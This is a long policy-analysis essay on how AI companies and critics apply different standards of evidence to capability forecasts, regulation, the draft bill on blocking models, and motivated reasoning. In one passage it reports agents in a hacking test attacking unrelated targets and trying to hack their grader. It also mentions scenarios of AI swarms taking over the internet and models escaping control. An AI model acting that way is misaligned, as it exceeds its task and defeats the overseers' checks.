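He also gives a political explanation. Transparency laws, export controls and data collection were "not enough", he writes, but "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology. If early testing rules would have been ineffective, as his other explanation holds, Anthropic was right not to seek them. But if Congress was merely unwilling, Anthropic may have thought the evidence sufficient all along and changed its position later because it had a better chance of success.

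### How clear the risks were in June

By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, which shares the title *Policy on the AI Exponential* with his essay.

This was strong evidence of danger in cybersecurity. But Anthropic also wanted mandatory tests for three other dangers: biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Amodei was still relying on a forecast for these, writing only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

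He could defend this without lowering his standard. A forecast that has come true for hacking deserves more trust about biology, and adding a subject to an existing testing system costs much less than building the system. But "clearly here" describes only part of the evidence behind the proposal. A lawmaker who applied that phrase strictly would have required tests only for hacking.

Export controls never had to meet this standard. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to expand and tighten them because he believes that a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one that was three years behind. He treats the controls as a way to keep options open. This reasoning has some merit, because a government can lift a ban later but can't take back chips it has let companies sell. Unlike a test, a chip ban also doesn't require anyone to know which dangerous ability will appear first.

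Even so, if powerful AI didn't arrive, the controls would have lost chip makers sales and strained governments' relations with China for a much smaller benefit. Amodei doesn't discuss this possibility, although he describes the burden of premature safety laws in detail. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it would bear little of the harm and might gain from the controls. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to seek an estimate of the harm from someone else, though Amodei may still be right about the controls.

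Amodei's case for delaying stricter measures has a timing problem. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that powerful AI may be only a year or two away. If a law takes three years and the technology takes two, Congress would have had to start a year ago to have the law ready in time. He proposes laying foundations now so that governments can respond faster later. That could work if the foundations include legal powers that take effect when a model fails a specified test. If they consist only of more research and discussion, Congress would still have to pass a law after the danger appeared.

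Amodei recommends this kind of conditional preparation for medicine. He wants drug regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept an AI prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that they can use the method as soon as it works. This does little harm if the forecast fails, because regulators would still require the animal tests. He also wants them to consider "more radical" forms of accelerated approval and to avoid excessive scepticism. Those proposals need stronger evidence, since a regulator who expects wonderful drugs may approve a bad one too quickly.

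The forecast can also change what a policy costs. To protect workers, Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. He thinks growth driven by AI would probably offset much of the cost. If AI progress stalled, that growth wouldn't come, but AI would also push fewer people into lower-paid jobs, so the insurance would pay out less. The tax incentives are riskier, because the government could pay employers to keep workers they never meant to dismiss.

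### From testing to slowing down

In June, Amodei warned against pursuing stricter measures before the evidence supported them. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons, both based on events since the spring. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. He emphasised that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of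 damage.

New evidence explains at least part of the shift. The incident showed that agents could cooperate in a harmful way that nobody had asked for, which is more informative than another rise in benchmark scores. Anthropic's August risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, which is smaller than his wording suggests.

Another of Amodei's reasons was that delay had become more useful. He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act independently, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty of misbehaviour to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

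This is a legitimate reason to support a slowdown now but not in 2023, even for someone whose forecast and standard of evidence never changed, because a delay that prevents more harm is justified at a lower probability of danger. But laboratory research is only one use of the time. Amodei also wants to give the public longer to decide how society should use AI, and the public could have started deciding that in 2023.

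Amodei's standard of evidence may have changed as well. In June he wanted binding rules because the risks were already visible, whereas the swarm that could take over the internet was a prediction. Slowing an industry is also a greater burden than testing its products, so it would normally require stronger evidence. Amodei could answer that the possible harm had grown even faster than the burden of preventing it. Without his probabilities, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from his view of the harm.

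The burden of coordinated pacing would also fall unevenly. Amodei argues that it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is most attractive to a company in the lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. But Karpf also reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, so the proposal did not appeal only to the leader. Customers, and patients waiting for the cures Amodei expects from AI, would bear losses that don't appear in any developer's accounts.

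Anthropic immediately committed only to the least demanding step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. It made limits on the pace of progress depend on agreement with other companies and governments. Like the company's June position on a pause, this is consistent with thinking that a slowdown by one developer would achieve little.

### The October bill

Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government block models that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". By October the company was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would give the government a much narrower power. Politico published the text on 16 October.

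*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than \$1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would first have to convince a federal court.

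In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

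A court that weighed only the first kind of harm would never block anything. The draft is less extreme, because a case must already involve a serious danger, and a judge could weigh that danger without being told to.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a new model would help a terrorist group build a biological weapon, but the work would take 18 months. The danger could be severe and even likely without being imminent. If the developer had let people download the model, the government could no longer recall it by the time a court was ready to act.

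The conditions also distinguish too little between large and enormous harms. Suppose blocking a leading model for three months would cost society \$1 billion. If the block would prevent \$2 billion of damage, it is worthwhile only when the chance of that damage is above 50 percent. If it would prevent a pandemic costing \$1 trillion, any chance above 0.1 percent is enough. A standard of proof that suits the first case is therefore far too strict for the second.

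New evidence can't explain why Anthropic moved from "significant" risk in its June proposal to "imminent" risk in its draft bill. By Amodei's account, the danger had grown since June, which was a reason to let the government act on less proof. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation" of the June proposal's ideas "into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But "imminent" excludes significant risks that are still years away.

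Cimino's better defence was that officials could abuse a power to halt models, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". Anthropic had some grounds for this fear. Hashim says a capricious administration targeted the company, and Mowshowitz writes that the government had already blocked Claude Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" and argued its case only afterwards. If wrongful blocks are common, false alarms do more harm, and the government should have to produce stronger evidence.

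Anthropic would bear much of the harm from a wrongful block on its own models, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed catastrophe. The balance Anthropic considers right may therefore be closer to what is best for the company than to what is best for society. Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first. The text of a draft isn't enough to establish that, and Cimino noted that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted.

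Cimino compared the power with emergency action against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases the government can obtain a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. A similar order for AI that expired within days would do little harm if the alarm proved false. The court could then demand much stronger evidence before keeping the model off the market, which would limit abuse without requiring full proof at the start.

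In June, Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, which asked governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. According to Hashim, the October draft of Anthropic's bill let evaluators certify themselves and never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Yet the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. By its own June condition, Anthropic should have opposed that part of its bill. Cimino later conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

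The draft's lack of any power to update standards also conflicts with Amodei's main argument against early legislation, which was that rigid laws adapt badly to a fast-moving technology. Only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules, even though Anthropic's Jack Clark had recently suggested that full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security and automated research than its main rival in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act.

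Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had told investors earlier in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, so new evidence could explain the tougher proposal. Politics could also explain it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, with voters unhappy about AI.

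### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Researchers at Google DeepMind considered a similar choice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out their research priorities for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). They reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. But they think precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, so they postpone work on some risks until they know how the relevant capabilities will arise.

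They are willing to wait because they expect that AI will not usually make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and other inputs grow smoothly, so evidence should appear before the danger does. They accept that the overall pace may accelerate, which would shorten the warning. If a worrying sign appeared 10 points before a dangerous level on Epoch's index, a developer would have nearly nine months to respond at 14 points a year, but only about four months at twice that rate. A company that defers a risk because progress is smooth therefore needs to check regularly how fast that progress is.

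Like Amodei, the researchers would act early on some dangers and later on others, depending on the harm and on how much they expect to learn. Unlike him, they were choosing their own precautions, and a company can abandon a research project far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill on developers' liability for AI catastrophes, which Anthropic opposed. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported a bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

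Liability is unusual among policies because a court can apply it without a forecast. The developer pays only if its system does harm, so people who think forecasts are too unreliable to justify safety rules should find liability relatively attractive. If the forecast is wrong, companies may still buy needless insurance or delay useful products. Liability also works badly for the worst disasters, which could do more damage than any company could pay for. But a developer that opposes advance rules because the evidence for the forecast is weak would need a different argument to oppose liability.

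OpenAI did not take that position consistently. In September it asked for a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, a measure based directly on a capability forecast. Its support for one state bill and one reporting rule doesn't show whether OpenAI demands less evidence for subsidies or export rules than for safety laws. Google DeepMind's research paper doesn't show what Google wants from legislators either.

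### A defence of separate standards for companies and governments

Most developers who apply different standards don't explain why, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor openly defend the practice. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that forecasts of human extinction from AI may help companies and other private decision-makers, but argue that governments should not use them to justify costly restrictions.

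Part of their argument is about legitimacy. They write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company's board can bet its own money on a hunch, but officials who restrict the release of AI models owe the people affected an explanation. Presumably they would owe it even if the hunch later proved right, so this reason for a higher standard is not only about the harm a false alarm would do.

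The rest of the argument is that no good explanation exists. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed many small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ greatly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent. A precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 1 percent would be justified by the experts' figure but not by the superforecasters'.

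A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks. Because such events hardly affect either forecaster's average score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

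These are serious objections to basing a law on an estimate of the chance of extinction, but they give much less support to a company that rejects a capability forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones are easier to predict than extinction, and that forecasters can build a meaningful record by predicting them. They worry instead that benchmarks are too limited a guide to real work, which is a reason to measure the effects of AI in workplaces. The hypothetical company's witness, who called the evidence for automated research too weak for a reporting rule, would be misusing their argument, because the rule concerned a capability and imposed very little burden.

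The line between private and public decisions is also blurry. If the company's lease turns out badly, its owners lose money they chose to risk, but if it releases a dangerous model, the victims may be people who never agreed to the risk. They could reasonably reject the belief that the model was safe, just as its developer could reasonably reject the belief that it was dangerous. A principle that requires governments to justify restrictions doesn't explain why companies may impose risks on others without a similar justification.

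### Whether uncertainty favours inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the forecasts, and they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim they promise to defend in a later essay. A reader commenting below the essay asks how they can be confident of this when nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepts their advice that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

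The objection is right about the prediction. There are no past cases to consult, so whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk of extinction is as hard to establish as the risk itself. Someone who dismisses a 3 percent estimate for lack of evidence can't rely on an equally unsupported estimate of what would happen without restrictions.

It doesn't defeat the argument from legitimacy, which is about what governments should do when nobody knows. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric", since the people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. Many legal systems treat criminal charges this way, for good reason. But Narayanan and Kapoor also use the asymmetry to leave possible underestimates out of their discussion, while they examine several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate. A burden of proof determines who loses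 if the evidence is inconclusive. It doesn't justify looking for errors on only one side, just as it doesn't justify a criminal court refusing to hear the prosecution's witnesses.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which researchers from many countries write to inform governments, presents the choice without favouring either side. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan one of its senior advisers, though neither role implies agreement with every passage.

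The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the danger of waiting more strongly. In a passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, it warns that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the harm afterwards. It also explains that the safety research needed to address a possible loss of human control over AI systems could take a long time. If progress were very fast and AI systems often concealed their aims, a government that waited for a clear danger might not have that time.

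The dilemma exposes a weakness in the rule that governments should leave AI alone until someone justifies restricting it. That rule favours waiting whenever the evidence is poor, but the evidence may be poor because the danger is arriving faster than anyone can study it. But the dilemma doesn't show that governments should restrict AI. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the risk of entrenching a useless law is as much a part of the dilemma as the risk of acting too late.

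Governments could reduce the conflict by starting with rules that produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this should be the first aim of AI regulation, and they list 15 goals for governments that want to identify and study the risks. They warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s benefited from calls for more evidence. Those cases are a good reason to ask what evidence would satisfy an opponent of regulation. They don't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to become more responsive to evidence.

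Amodei, his critics and the sceptics could therefore agree on a good deal of disclosure and outside testing. They would still disagree about measures such as a slowdown, which may have to start before the evidence is complete. Even for such measures, a burden of proof is fairer when the side that bears it can get the evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* cautions that commercial incentives may bias what companies find out about their own systems. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would have had to prove its case in court, but Mowshowitz expected that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator chosen by the developer. If Congress wants the government to meet a demanding standard before blocking a model, it should also give the government its own access to the developer's models and records.

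## Whether people ask less of conclusions they prefer

A company's interests could change its standard of evidence without anyone lying. The hypothetical company's board wanted to expand, and its witness wanted to avoid a law. They may have judged the same forecast differently because they hoped for different conclusions. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning and have studied it mainly in students and online volunteers.

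### Two questions about the same evidence

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which people tested themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a paper strip. The researchers told some people that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people for whom an unchanged strip was bad news stared at it much longer before accepting the result. They were also more likely to repeat the test.

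Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a stack of cards, most of them unfavorable, and to stop once they reached a firm conclusion. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept turning cards over, looking for favorable evidence.

Another psychologist, Thomas Gilovich, explains such results by the question people ask about a claim. When they like the claim, they ask "Can I believe this?", and they can find some support for almost anything. When they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can say no because almost any evidence has a flaw.

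Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this idea on 44 students. The researchers first used a questionnaire to label each student as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then had to check a claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, every man of one type had died early. They saw four cards, one for each man, with his emotional type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death".

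To test the claim that all the low types died early, the right cards to turn over are "low" and "late death", because only a low type who died late could refute it. Most people overlook the "late death" card. The researchers chose at random which type the claim was about, and 11 of 24 students picked the right cards when the claim threatened their own type, compared with 2 of 20 when it didn't.

The students who wanted the claim to be false reasoned better, because they looked for evidence against it. Likewise, a witness who dislikes a forecast may find real flaws that the board never looked for. Pointing out the witness's motive doesn't answer the criticism, though it is fair to ask why nobody raised the criticism before the company signed the lease.

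In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander popularised the phrase "isolated demand for rigor" for one form of this behaviour, in which people hold an opponent's claim to a standard they would never apply to the claims they rely on themselves. A company does this if it spends billions on the strength of a forecast and then dismisses the same forecast in front of lawmakers because it comes from only 13 models. A campaigner does it by rejecting a company's staff survey as too small and then citing an equally small survey that found harm. The phrase doesn't apply if the consequences of error justify the stricter standard, so someone has to check that first.

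### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In a well-known experiment on biased judgement, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side could object simply because its opponents had the weaker method.

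The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, each side reported holding its original view more strongly.

Later studies support the finding about ratings more than the reported change of view. In 2014, online participants who read similar material disagreed in much the same way about the quality of the studies. But Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that mixed evidence rarely pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one.

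*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants in total. In each experiment, people evaluated information that was as similar as possible except that it either supported or challenged their politics. In a typical example, researchers attributed the same welfare policy to one party or the other. The average correlation between people's judgements and whether the information suited their politics was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size.

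Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. But when Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, each side thought the other was much more biased. People who work for AI companies and people who campaign against them probably make the same mistake about each other.

### Reasonable doubt about surprising evidence

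The death-penalty ratings could also come from people with no preference. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that executions deter murder. Good studies get the answer right 90 percent of the time, bad ones get it right half the time, and the reader thinks a new study is equally likely to be either. The reader should then be about 60 percent confident that the study is good if it finds deterrence, but 34 percent confident if it finds the opposite, even though the methods are the same. A reader who starts out only 20 percent sure of deterrence should reach the opposite ratings.

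It is sensible to doubt a result that conflicts with what one already has good reason to believe. If a kitchen scale shows that a cat weighs 40 kilograms, the owner should suspect the scale. Most people who take a medical test also have good reason to think they are healthy, so reasonable surprise may explain some of the extra time spent watching the saliva strip.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects the two standard designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as leading to a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile source. Changing the result or the source changes both how pleasant the information is and how plausible it seems given the participant's beliefs, so researchers can't tell which caused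 the difference in ratings. Ditto and colleagues mostly combined experiments with one of these designs. They acknowledge that explanations based on prior beliefs are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely", and they tried to limit the problem by counting only judgements of the information itself, not changes in people's general attitudes.

In disputes about AI, too, uneven scrutiny may reflect either preference or prior beliefs. Someone who has watched many technologies arrive late can reasonably examine a forecast of rapid progress more closely than a forecast of slow progress. But prior beliefs are a weak justification for a company that applies different standards to a forecast in its boardroom and in testimony, when its board and its witness rely on the same forecasters.

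### Experiments that isolate the motive

One way around the problem is to give people messages from which a perfectly rational person would learn nothing about the source, as Thaler (2020) did in *The Fake News Effect*. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate science and social mobility, each giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. It came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

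Since people had already said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, each source was equally likely to send either message:

$$\frac{P(\text{“higher”} \mid \text{True News})}{P(\text{“higher”} \mid \text{Fake News})} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1$$

The message should therefore not have affected anyone's trust in its source, whatever they believed beforehand. But people thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again when he repeated the experiment with new participants a year later. People were also too ready to trust good news about their own performance.

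In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created artificial loyalties to remove differences in prior knowledge between groups. They gave people a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*. Participants judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers separated people's ability to tell true statements from false ones from their general willingness to accept statements. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants set a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their team, even though the teams were equally knowledgeable about the two countries. A developer could run a similar blinded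 experiment on its own staff.

Tappin has also found evidence of wishful thinking, in a study of the 2016 American presidential election. Some people expected the candidate they opposed to win, so he and his colleagues could compare the influence of people's wishes with that of their expectations. PsyPost reports that people changed their minds most when a poll favoured the result they wanted, and that polls confirming their expectations had little extra influence. This design is weaker than randomly assigning loyalties, because people who want different results may differ in other ways.

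These experiments give good evidence that preferences can change standards of evidence, but not that the effect is always present or large. Of eight earlier experiments that Thaler lists, three found that people learned more from good news than from bad, and five did not. A difference of 9 points could matter a great deal when a forecast is close to an action threshold, but very little when it is far away. The participants were not executives with shares to sell, and they did not have to defend their judgements to colleagues. Higher stakes might increase the bias, while having to answer to colleagues might reduce it.

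### What funding does to research

Better evidence about organisations comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. They combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

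A study can pass those checks and still favour its sponsor. A company might compare its drug with a weak competitor, or choose insensitive test animals, as in the bisphenol A experiments. AI developers can similarly choose which benchmark to extend, which date to start from, and whether to publish the result.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. Medical reviewers can compare hundreds of studies of similar questions, but only a few companies publish AI forecasts, which rely partly on unreleased models that outsiders can't see. A drug company also nearly always wants the same answer. An AI developer may want investors to expect rapid progress and lawmakers to expect slow progress, so readers can't tell the direction of the bias from its funding alone. Forecasts do have an advantage over drug studies because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

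Even in medicine, a reader can infer little about a particular study from the average. If bias accounted for the entire difference in results, about 79 percent of the favourable findings in manufacturers' studies would still have been favourable under other funding. A reader who threw out every such study would lose a lot of correct information.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

If commercial interests inflated AI forecasts, we would expect company leaders to have predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Todd concludes that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. AI researchers underestimated progress, and superforecasters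 and the public underestimated it even more.

Todd's own predictions were also mostly too slow. Several come from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
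| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | \$90 billion by end of 2026 | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that on this kind of curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

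This record is less conclusive than it looks. One unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all these forecasts too slow, so they don't count as many independent mistakes. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of it. Company leaders also choose which predictions to make in public, while panel members answer the questions they receive. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, has some interest in showing that such views weren't hype, though Todd is frank in the article about having made errors.

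AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's scorecard. By August 2026, it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four of them wrong. The four included predictions by Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the website grades predictions only as hits or misses, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, which suggests that Amodei was early about his own company and perhaps much too early about everyone else. Five predictions are also far too few to establish anyone's accuracy, especially when the website picks the most prominent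 ones.

The one prediction it marked correct was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but accepts that the record on capabilities seems to favour those who expected rapid progress over many of their critics. That is a weak reason to be less confident in the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted with the experts' higher one. It is weak because forecasters who misjudge AI's progress in mathematics may still judge extinction risk correctly.

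The company leaders erred in the direction their interests would predict, but the superforecasters, who had no products to sell, made larger errors in the other direction. A reader who ignored the leaders because of their motives and trusted the superforecasters instead would have been less prepared. We can't tell from the scores whether the leaders did better because they had seen unreleased models or because they were optimists in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

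### Do companies warn of danger to make money?

Some critics suspect that AI companies have commercial motives for their warnings as well as their promises. Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The companies might be advertising, by implying that a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. They might be distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or they might want rules that only a few large, well-connected companies could satisfy.

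Alexander considers all three clearly false. One of his arguments is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Some people have risked or given up money to issue warnings. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked \$2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026.

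This shows that people can reach the same conclusion without a commercial reason, and it should end the idea that companies invented the danger. It doesn't show that company employees and outsiders are equally worried, which would require asking both groups the same questions. It also doesn't show why a company issued a warning at a particular time or chose a particular remedy.

Alexander also points out that some company leaders held these views long before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped that organisations building AI would cooperate. Amodei believed in the risk eight years before Anthropic existed, so a desire to sell its shares can't have caused that belief. His 2026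 proposal to slow AI development jointly also resembles the cooperation he hoped for in 2017.

Amodei could have sincerely believed in the danger for 13 years and still, without noticing, prefer remedies that suit his company. The narrow blocking power in the October draft of Anthropic's bill is a better place to look for commercial influence than the warnings, though fear of arbitrary blocks could also explain why that power is narrow.

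Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be very stupid. Warnings of extinction do seem a risky way to advertise, since they can frighten customers and encourage regulation. But companies sometimes make bad business decisions, so this argument is weaker than the other two.

The charge of commercial motive is also weak because critics can make it fit almost anything. They can say Anthropic is advertising if it emphasises the danger, and protecting its share price if it plays the danger down in its prospectus. An explanation that would have worked equally well for the opposite statement gives no reason to think either statement is false. Critics also have to apply the charge evenly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says he isn't worried, but he runs a \$3 billion AI company, so his view suits his interests too. Campaigners who need donations and commentators who need readers also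 have an interest in what they say.

### What a motive shows about a statement

The likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for safety tests also works for statements. Suppose a company announces that AI will soon do most of its research, and a listener initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company's private evidence supports the claim. If the evidence supports it, the company would make the announcement 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, a careful company would still make the announcement 10 percent of the time, and a company eager to impress investors would make it 60 percent.

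| Company | Likelihood ratio | Listener's confidence after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 79% |
| Eager to impress | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 39% |

The company's motive makes its announcement much weaker evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it. A listener would be wrong to drop below 30 percent because the company stood to gain, unless the company was more likely to make the announcement when its evidence was poor. Likewise, when the witness tells a legislature that the evidence is too weak, lawmakers should give that opinion less weight because the company would rather avoid the law, but they shouldn't conclude that the evidence must be strong.

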